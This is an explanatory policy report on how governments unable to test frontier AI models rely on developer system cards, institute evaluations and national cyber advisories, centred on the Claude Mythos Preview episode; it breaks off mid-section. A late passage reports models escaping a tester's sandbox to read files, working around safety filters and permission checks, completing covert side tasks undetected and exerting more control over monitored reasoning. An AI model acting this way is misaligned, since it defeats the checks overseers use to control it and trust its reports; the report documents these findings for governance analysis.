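# Developer system cards as evidence for governments that cannot test frontier AI models

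## Which governments cannot test frontier models, and what do they have to decide?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train these models, and people almost everywhere use them. Most governments take no part in testing them. If an official in Lima or Nairobi wants to know whether a new model can write working malware, or whether it refuses the same requests in Spanish or Kiswahili as in English, the official usually has to read what others have published.

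The main document of this kind is the system card, sometimes called a model card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it. Two public institutes also publish their own test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official name, also the title of its NIST web page, is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Governments can also use the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts, and the disclosures that the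 European Union and some US states require by law.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", adding that the dependence varies in degree. Britain hosts no frontier developer, yet its institute tests frontier models before release, while the governments in the weakest position, the governments without model access, lack both early access to the models and the staff and tools to test them in depth.

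### What each step of access reveals

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and inspect it directly. The companies with the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell the outputs. Customers send text through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) and receive text back. Evaluators call this black-box access.

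Anyone with an account can test a released model in this way. A government can learn how the product answers questions about national law, say, or how well it handles a local language, but it cannot learn much about the most the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a released product's safeguards hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. When the product refuses to design a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether the model is incapable of it or a filter blocked the answer. This testing also happens only after release, when people with bad intentions have had access to the model for as long as the tester has.

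A tester with early access still sees only inputs and outputs, but sees them before the public does. The developer can also switch off the filters, show the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), or supply a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The tester can then tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it, and estimate how much of the protection comes from the safeguards. Nobody can try every input, so the result still depends on how skilfully the tester prompts the model.

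Testers with partial access to a model's internals can work around some of these limits. Log-probabilities, for example, show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, but a tester with log-probabilities can calculate its likelihood directly. Partial access may also include fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the tester's own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

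Full inspection also lets testers read and alter the model's internal states while it works. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods exposed dangerous capabilities that input-output testing had missed. They sort access into three formal levels and note that each deeper level raises the risk of a developer's secrets leaking. Developers therefore limit access, and they also limit testing time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

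The developer almost always decides who gets access to what. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, describes outside access as "dependent on developer discretion" and access to internals as highly limited. It also lists "outside-the-box" access, which includes training details, source code, logs and internal documents, along with the chance to fine-tune the model and versions of it that lack the usual refusals. In a system card, the developer publishes a small selection of the written material.

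Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone may download the model, run it locally and adapt it, as Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. In principle a government could inspect such a model as closely as its makers can, but it needs the hardware to run it. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the graphics processors that AI models run on. Most other countries have to choose between running small models on conventional servers and using a foreign provider. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. A government that did manage to run it would be studying a model somewhat behind the frontier.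 Woodward and Rogoyski report that when AISI and CAISI set Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

Governments can lose even ordinary customer access to a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A government that plans to test models through a commercial account has to allow for the possibility of losing access.

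### Who has early access

The United States has the most extensive testing arrangements on record. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

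A few other governments have negotiated their way into this group. Anthropic has signed a memorandum with Australia that provides for joint evaluations and sharing findings on new capabilities. It likens the memorandum to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which include early access. But building the capacity to test models takes longer than signing a memorandum, and Australia's own institute was still "being established" in May 2026, when Australia made a separate agreement with Britain to exchange testing expertise (Australian Government, 2026).

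These are voluntary arrangements between a state and a company, and they give no other state any rights. NIST also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among CAISI's tasks. This suggests that CAISI will not choose its tests with a foreign regulator's needs in mind, though it is no reason to distrust a particular measurement.

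### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on whether the remaining governments could use the law to obtain what they cannot negotiate. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills for rules on general-purpose AI. They covered the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Peru, Chile, Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

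None of the twenty countries hosts a frontier developer, which Schwab and colleagues define as a company headquartered there that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. France and Canada come closest, with Mistral AI and Cohere, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold. The researchers chose the countries deliberately rather than at random, because they wanted to include every major region and work in languages the team could handle. They used a composite score of economic, military, technical and diplomatic weight to check that the sample covered a wide range, from Kenya at 3.42 to France at 8.15. They warn against generalising from the result.

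Hosting no frontier developer is not the same as being unable to test. The sample includes Britain, which tests a good deal, and leaves out most of the world's small and poor states, where evaluation bodies of any kind are probably rarer. The figures are therefore more likely to overstate the average government's capacity to test than to understate it.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. A provision is roughly one section of a document, so the total reflects how much governments have written more than their legal force. Only six provisions are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies or draft legislation. Four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and just two apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act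 on AI. The study's abstract reports no binding duty on developers outside the EU, which conflicts with the study's detailed finding on the Korean article. The detailed finding seems safer to follow.

Ninety of the provisions record self-assessment, in which the organisation that builds or uses a system also judges it. Thirty allow an independent third party to do the assessment, and some allow either. Most of the documents that call for a safety test don't specify the benchmark or the result that would count as failure. Only two of all the provisions, one in the EU code of practice and one in AISI's description of its own methods, mention tests of human uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Human uplift is close to the central question for a government worried about biological weapons, but its own rules will almost certainly not require anyone to test for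 it.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is the only one of them with the power to act on what it finds. Britain's institute depends on companies to submit their models, has no statutory mandate, and cannot compel a change to a model however bad the result. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the bodies outside the EU lack authority, not capability. The lack of authority is well supported, but their data cannot show whether the bodies are capable, because they recorded each body's legal powers and, as they acknowledge, not its staff, budget or technical skill.

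### Taking part in a test and running one

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings, and publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. The paper divides control over a test into two kinds of authority, and a government can have a share of one without having any of the other. Design authority covers what to test and how to score it, while infrastructure authority covers the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test runs on.

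Kenya is Adan and colleagues' main example. It is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises. In the February 2025 exercise on how models behave in different languages, Kenyan staff annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the annotation guide. Kenya had a larger part in the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Its staff brought regional risks into the exercise by building ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Besides the two institutes leading the exercise, only one other contributed new tasks. The Kenyan tasks ran on Singapore's platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's guides. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running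 a model in either exercise.

This caused a practical problem. The agent exercise used AI models to grade results, and their grades differed from those of human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grading model. In most risk categories, the disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. So the people best able to notice a wrong Kiswahili score had little control over the scoring.

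Money does not fully explain the pattern. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either, while Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises. Adan and colleagues worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and they note that members may have had roles that were not documented. Canada or Kenya may also have agreed to specialise. Still, on this record, network membership cannot be treated as evidence that a government can test. Even a member that runs tests may be working far from the frontier. The language exercise used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which are both open-weight, so nobody needed early access.

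Kenya has both the gap in law and the gap in equipment. A bill before its parliament would place assessment duties on AI providers and have a regulator accredit auditors. If the bill passes, the state could demand evidence from developers well before it could reproduce any of that evidence itself.

### The decisions that will not wait

A government that cannot test a model still has to decide what to do about it. If it does nothing, people in the country can use the model once the developer opens its service there. The government's decisions fall into four groups, which call for different kinds of evidence.

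The most frequent decision is whether to buy an AI service. Ministries, schools and hospitals usually buy these services as part of a larger software contract, and they need to know how a particular product behaves in a particular job. A state has more leverage here than in its other decisions because it can refuse to pay. Japan, for example, already asks suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets. But the model may change after the contract is signed, so evidence about one version can become out of date.

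Central banks and health regulators supervise firms that buy models, rather than buying the models themselves. Regulators have to decide whether banks may use a model to assess loans, or whether courts may use one to draft rulings, and on what conditions. Supervisors can press the firms they license, as the central bank of the United Arab Emirates does when it expects outside reviews of AI suppliers. But their authority extends only to those firms, which may know no more about a model's inner workings than the supervisor does.

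Restricting or blocking a model needs a stronger justification, because it takes something away from people who already use it. How much a government must know about the model depends on what it wants to forbid. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. An election authority can ban deceptive synthetic videos of candidates without knowing anything about the model that made them. An authority that wants to block a model because it could help someone build a weapon must know what the model can do and decide what level of capability is unacceptable. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so the authority has no existing threshold to copy.

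Governments also have to decide when to warn the operators of power grids, hospitals, banks and other critical systems. Attackers may use a model that nobody in the country has bought or approved, so blocking it at home would not help much. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has issued advisories on the use of AI to exploit software flaws. A body in that position needs to know early, but only approximately, what the newest models make easier. It can tolerate more errors than a regulator who blocks a product, because an unnecessary warning takes operators only some hours of work, although repeated unnecessary warnings would teach them to stop reading.

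These decisions differ so much that a document may be good enough for one and useless for another. Governments can judge a source by its completeness, timeliness and checkability. A source is complete if it covers what the decision needs. A hospital whose patients speak Kiswahili, for example, learns little from tests in English. A source is timely if it arrives before the government has to decide. A warning published after the first attacks is too late to protect their victims. A source is checkable if an outsider can verify its claims, which matters because the company that writes a system card also sells the model, and a minister who relies on the card will have to answer for the decision.

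## What have governments without access actually relied on?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to put it on sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it supplied the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had anything similar. Governments elsewhere had to decide what to tell their banks, hospitals and power companies about a model their own staff could not use. Several published advice within days, and a few disclosed what they had read before writing it.

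### Who had Mythos Preview

The launch partners were nearly all American technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. About 40 other organisations received the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, but Anthropic did not name them. Britain had access through UK AISI, which tested the model and published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

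Officials in the European Union had at most conversations with Anthropic. POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos in mid-April, and according to The Decoder, only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was talking to the company. The talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment on any contact. The European AI Office was in dialogue with Anthropic under the EU code of practice, but POLITICO got no answer when it asked whether the dialogue covered Mythos or whether the office had access. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, thought the decision not to release the model had sidelined the EU, because a market launch would have brought binding obligations.

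Finance ministries also lacked access. When euro-area ministers discussed the model with banking supervisors on 4 May, no EU government had it. The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reports that, shortly before the meeting, a senior EU official complained that governments were only hearing rumours about the model's capabilities. Yet by the meeting, Anthropic's account had been public for nearly four weeks and AISI's test results for three. The ministries either had not absorbed the published evidence or wanted something it did not contain.

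Michael Theurer, chief banking supervisor at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, urged European governments to ask Anthropic or Washington to share the Mythos technology, because banks without it could not find out which of their own weaknesses it would expose. A system card can report that a model finds flaws in operating systems and browsers, but not which flaws it would find in one savings bank's payment software. Much of the dispute over Mythos was about this kind of access, in which an organisation uses the model to search its own systems. A government may badly want this access without planning to measure what the model can do in general.

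Not every authority thought access was necessary. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that immediate, broad access could endanger Swiss banks because Mythos might produce more findings than their incident teams could handle, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes a policy advisory from Australia's home affairs department, which told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected. Both positions are compatible with the Bundesbank's if most organisations have a backlog of known flaws to fix before they need a frontier model to find new ones. Large banks with old, interconnected systems are the most likely exception.

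The ministers' meeting produced no agreement on access. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, while the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model. The Next Web first attributed the opposition to a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve newcomers without compromising the government's own use. Its later report cited the risk of misuse and a shortage of secure facilities. The European Central Bank questioned the chief risk officers of euro-area banks about their preparations, which gave it information about the banks' defences but not about the model.

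Access then widened unevenly. In mid-May Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to Mythos, that OpenAI had offered the EU access to its own latest model, and that three Japanese banks had reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The banks' access does not establish that the Japanese government could test the model, although Japan's safety institute has an early-access arrangement with Anthropic. In India, the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were checking their products against Mythos in a secure environment by late May, officials told Bloomberg (*Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws*, 2026).

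Canada's government gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on 2 June through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Reevely and Osman, 2026). The access came when Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Global News). Ten days later, a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order lasted until 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Singapore's digital ministry drew a lesson from this in a parliamentary answer on 7 July. It expects export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access to frontier models, and plans to spread its reliance across several providers (MDDI, 2026).

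### What the national statements cite

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model* that it had "reviewed the published technical material" and that the model was "currently unavailable for independent testing". The statement is undated, but the national broadcaster, RTÉ, covered it on 13 April in *Irish cybersecurity watchdog issues update on new Anthropic AI model*. On the same day, AISI, a public institute in the neighbouring UK, published its tests of the model, which was unavailable to Ireland and nearly everyone else.

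The Irish centre described the model cautiously, writing that the capabilities "described by Anthropic" "appear" to mark a significant change. It was less cautious about attackers, writing that there was no indication that they had a comparable capability and that defenders held the advantage. A developer's technical material cannot establish what criminals and foreign intelligence services possess. The centre may have had its own threat intelligence, or it may have relied on Anthropic's claim that its model was far ahead of every other. Either way, the judgement was soon outdated. By 30 April Australia's cyber agency was warning that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of the techniques, and on 5 May Singapore's government described OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was more widely available, as comparable.

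The Isle of Man, a self-governing island between Ireland and Britain, issued its advisory on 16 April. Its cyber centre wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (Isle of Man CSC, 2026) that because of the restricted release, "independent evaluation of the model has not yet been undertaken". This was wrong, since AISI's evaluation had been public for three days. The statement shares wording with the Irish centre's text. Both refer to the way "hardware and software vulnerabilities are identified and patched", both say in nearly the same words that they expect disclosures to accelerate "over the coming months", and both recommend "patching discipline". The Manx centre probably worked from the Irish text, or from a source common to both, and turned a statement that outsiders could not test the model into a statement that none had.

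The mistake probably did little damage, because the advice to patch quickly and keep equipment inventories would have been the same. But it meant Manx readers missed AISI's main caveat, that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Australia issued notices both before and after better evidence arrived. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the first on 9 April, two days after the announcement. That notice (ASD, 2026) used Anthropic's blog post as its main example and introduced the claim about decades-old flaws with "According to Anthropic". It also cited a December 2025 warning from OpenAI and a blog post from Britain's cyber agency. No independent test existed yet, so an agency that wanted to warn people that week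 had to use the developer's account or stay vague.

In its update of 30 April, ASD (2026) led with AISI's evaluation. It also cited Mozilla, which had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox, and the researchers who had reproduced some of the model's techniques with open-weight models. Australia had meanwhile begun working with Anthropic, according to The Star's *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (23 April 2026). ASD concluded that events had confirmed its original guidance, and its list of precautions hardly changed. But the update described the threat more specifically and dropped the assumption that hostile actors would be many months behind the frontier.

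ASD also found AISI's results more reassuring than AISI's post justifies. It wrote that Mythos often failed to progress where networks were segmented, particularly between office systems and the "operational technology" that runs industrial equipment, and took this as a sign that existing defences work. AISI did report that Mythos could not complete its industrial simulation, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part, and AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. ASD works closely with British agencies and may have known more than the post contains, but the two public documents alone do not establish its conclusion.

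Other agencies continued to rely on the developer's account. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, cites "a recent report from Anthropic" and introduces the claim about working exploits with "Anthropic says". The advisory is undated, but it mentions "recent weeks" of commentary, so AISI had probably published by then. On 28 April, California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, still relied on what Anthropic "indicates". Its *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) also dated the announcement to 14 April, a week after the actual date.

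Singapore's government gave the fullest account of its method. According to Baker McKenzie's (2026) summary, its Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory on 15 April about what frontier models could "reportedly" do. On 5 May the digital minister told parliament that the government had no access to Mythos. The minister knew of no local bank that had access either, and said, "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves." The government instead used published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the major AI companies (MDDI, 2026). It was also talking to partners who had access to the model.

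Singapore acted on this evidence. The Cyber Security Agency wrote that day to the boards of all owners of critical infrastructure, telling them to review their defences, and began to reconsider the standards those owners must meet. The minister argued that the danger did not depend on Mythos alone, because open models would probably have similar abilities within months. A government that expects to need the same defences anyway can tolerate considerable uncertainty about any single model.

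There is less public evidence for India and Canada. India's CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory on 26 April. It described models that find flaws, write exploits and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The description closely matches what Anthropic and AISI had published. CERT-In told organisations to apply critical patches within 24 hours, ThePrint reported, while the government was still asking Anthropic for access. The timing and content of the advisory suggest that CERT-In relied on published material, but this is only an inference.

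Canada's banking regulator emailed the country's large banks and insurers about Mythos in April, GDN Online reported, citing documents that Reuters obtained. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met Anthropic executives before Canada had access. He told The Logic that he left the meeting confident in the government's own safety measures, as he had been going in, but a minister's confidence in national defences is not evidence about a model.

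### Where reliance on developers is documented

The statements show that five governments relied on what developers publish, but not that system cards have become the default evidence for governments without access. Ireland and Singapore both said that they could not test the model and had used published material. Australia, New Zealand and the Isle of Man cited Anthropic's own account, and for the first six days there was little else to cite.

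None of these five governments mentioned a system card, so their reliance on one is an inference. Australia referred to a blog post, New Zealand to a "report" and the Isle of Man to an "article", while Ireland's "technical material" could mean a system card, a blog post or both. An announcement presents a company's most striking results, whereas a system card is where a reader would look for the failed tests and the conditions under which the successful ones ran. An agency that read only the announcement relied on the developer without using the developer's most informative document.

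An agency may also have known more than its public citations show. Australia, Canada and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States and Britain in the Five Eyes alliance, and the two larger partners had access to Mythos from the start. In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies jointly warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months. An agency that has classified information from an ally may still cite a blog post because the post is already public. Ireland and Singapore are outside the alliance, so their statements are better evidence of how governments use public documents, although Singapore also had private contacts. None of these statements came from an African or Latin American government. Most of those governments have fewer contacts at AI companies and allied agencies than Singapore has, so they probably depend more on published documents,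 but the Mythos statements are not evidence of this.

### A warning without the evidence

In December 2026 governments had to respond to discoveries whose details nobody had published. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, but it named neither the systems nor the companies. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto*, pointed out the next day that no authority had identified the affected method.

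Outsiders could not tell at first which discovery the NSA meant, because two days before the warning Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer methods that the NSA wanted people to adopt. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on 3 December that the NSA's discovery was separate from Anthropic's, new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

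Britain knew this much because its American partner had told it through classified channels. Whitehouse did not say whether British cryptographers had reproduced the result or accepted the American account. For every other government, the British confirmation was an improvement on the NSA's announcement alone because a second competent agency had endorsed the claim, but nobody outside the circle could check it. The same day, Germany's BSI recommended a rapid switch to quantum-safe methods, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026), but an agency can give that advice without knowing what the flaw is.

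The companies identified themselves on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

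Withholding the methods is easy to defend, since a full account would help attackers before defenders had finished migrating. But it makes it hard for other governments to judge how quickly to migrate, because the informed parties are moving at different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027. Britain, which had a classified briefing, has kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to migrate by the end of 2030. A finance ministry elsewhere can be fairly sure that it should migrate, and UK NCSC's *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography* also recommends this, but the ministry lacks the details it needs to decide whether to pay to do so three years early.

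### Restrictions that rested on other grounds

Governments that restricted AI products before Mythos mostly did so without evidence of the models' maximum capabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025, so any government with enough hardware could have tested it. Italy's data protection authority instead asked the company what personal data its service collected and where that data was stored. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February and later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent.

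Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on 4 February 2025, citing the amount of data they collected and the risk that a foreign government could compel the company to hand it over. Officials could establish most of this from the privacy policy, the app's network traffic and Chinese law. Tests of how well R1 wrote code or answered questions about pathogens would not have helped them. The ban covered the app and the web service but not the weights, which people could still download and run on their own machines without sending anything to China.

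In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children without consent. The evidence was public because users requested and posted the images on the social network X. Malaysia's communications regulator had already demanded safeguards from X and xAI, and judged that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. The regulator did not need access to the model to judge this, because the harm had already happened and the companies had responded in writing.

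Deciding from public evidence whether to lift a block is harder than deciding whether to impose one. An official can see that a chatbot produces illegal images, but cannot establish from a few refusals that it has stopped. Indonesia conditionally restored access to Grok on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing the measures it had taken. The government said it would keep monitoring the service.

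## What does a system card contain, and what does it leave out?

None of the national statements on Mythos Preview mentioned its system card. System cards today are much larger than the format's inventors planned. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed in a paper published the following year that a trained model should come with a "model card", a page or two on its intended uses and on how accurately it works for different groups of people. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, which built the format into its site (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

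OpenAI widened the idea in March 2023 with a "system card" for GPT-4, which covered what outside experts had got the model to do before release and what OpenAI had changed as a result. System cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger Mowshowitz.

### Two cards from September 2026

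Anthropic and OpenAI published cards for new flagship models two days apart in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted customers. The card has just over 200 pages, including 49 on alignment (whether the model acts as its developer and users intend), 40 on capabilities, 31 on tests under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, and 27 on the model's possible welfare. The chapter on cybersecurity is 14 pages long.

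OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page with more than 50 figures. Like Anthropic's card, it includes capability results that a buyer could use. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model helps clinicians, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI corrected the card's health scores on 22 September, 19 days after publication, because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. A health ministry that had saved the first version would have the wrong scores.

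*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading developers and found that Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability as well as safety. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on how the whole system behaved. Google published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, so a reader interested in dangerous capabilities needs both documents.

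OpenAI and Anthropic test for dangerous capabilities in roughly the same areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In its most serious finding, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the threshold in its Preparedness Framework for a model that can break into well-protected systems without human guidance. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

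Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target. The two results may be compatible, since the targets and the working time could have differed. Outsiders cannot check because OpenAI withholds the names and configurations of the products Astra broke into. It does this to protect people who still use them unpatched. A government can reasonably act on the more serious finding, because a company has little to gain from exaggerating a danger that obliges it to restrict its own product.

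The alignment chapters also report unfavourable findings and the limits of favourable ones. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. When OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, it counted about half as many serious warnings as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cautions that its employees' work differs from outside customers' work.

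Outsiders contribute a small part of each card. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself. OpenAI summarises results from Irregular, UK AISI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the testing company Gray Swan, each in a page or less. AISI did not have time to finish testing whether Astra evades monitoring when it works as an agent, so it made no claim about how well anyone can monitor the model overall.

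Readers learn least about the release decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership agreed. Both relied on an internal Safeguards Report. The card contains only a public summary of that report because OpenAI considers some of the details useful to attackers. Readers can see the group's conclusion and much of the evidence, but not what the group found hard to decide.

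Anthropic has moved much of its reasoning out of the system card, which it publishes with each model, and into a risk report, which covers all its models and comes out less often. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which is redacted in its public version, devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. Its argument has eight numbered claims, and the first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

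The report describes the company's models as of 15 July. In the Fable 5.1 card, published on 1 September, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic concludes that this does not raise the risk above the August assessment. To judge this conclusion, a reader has to go back to the first claim in the report and work out how much the report's argument depended on it. An official who reads only the card sees how the assessment changed but misses most of the argument behind it.

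The published text can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists corrections made two days after release, including fixes to charts labelled with the wrong model name. OpenAI logged six sets of changes to the Astra card in its first four weeks. The developers deserve credit for listing the changes, but a ministry that cites a card should record the date of the version it read.

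### A biological-weapons claim, from threat to verdict

OpenAI treats Astra as "High" for biological and chemical weapons but not as "Critical". High means the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI has safeguards for that level. A Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new weapon, or could complete the whole engineering process without a human. The claim that Astra falls short of Critical therefore matters a good deal to any country where the model is sold.

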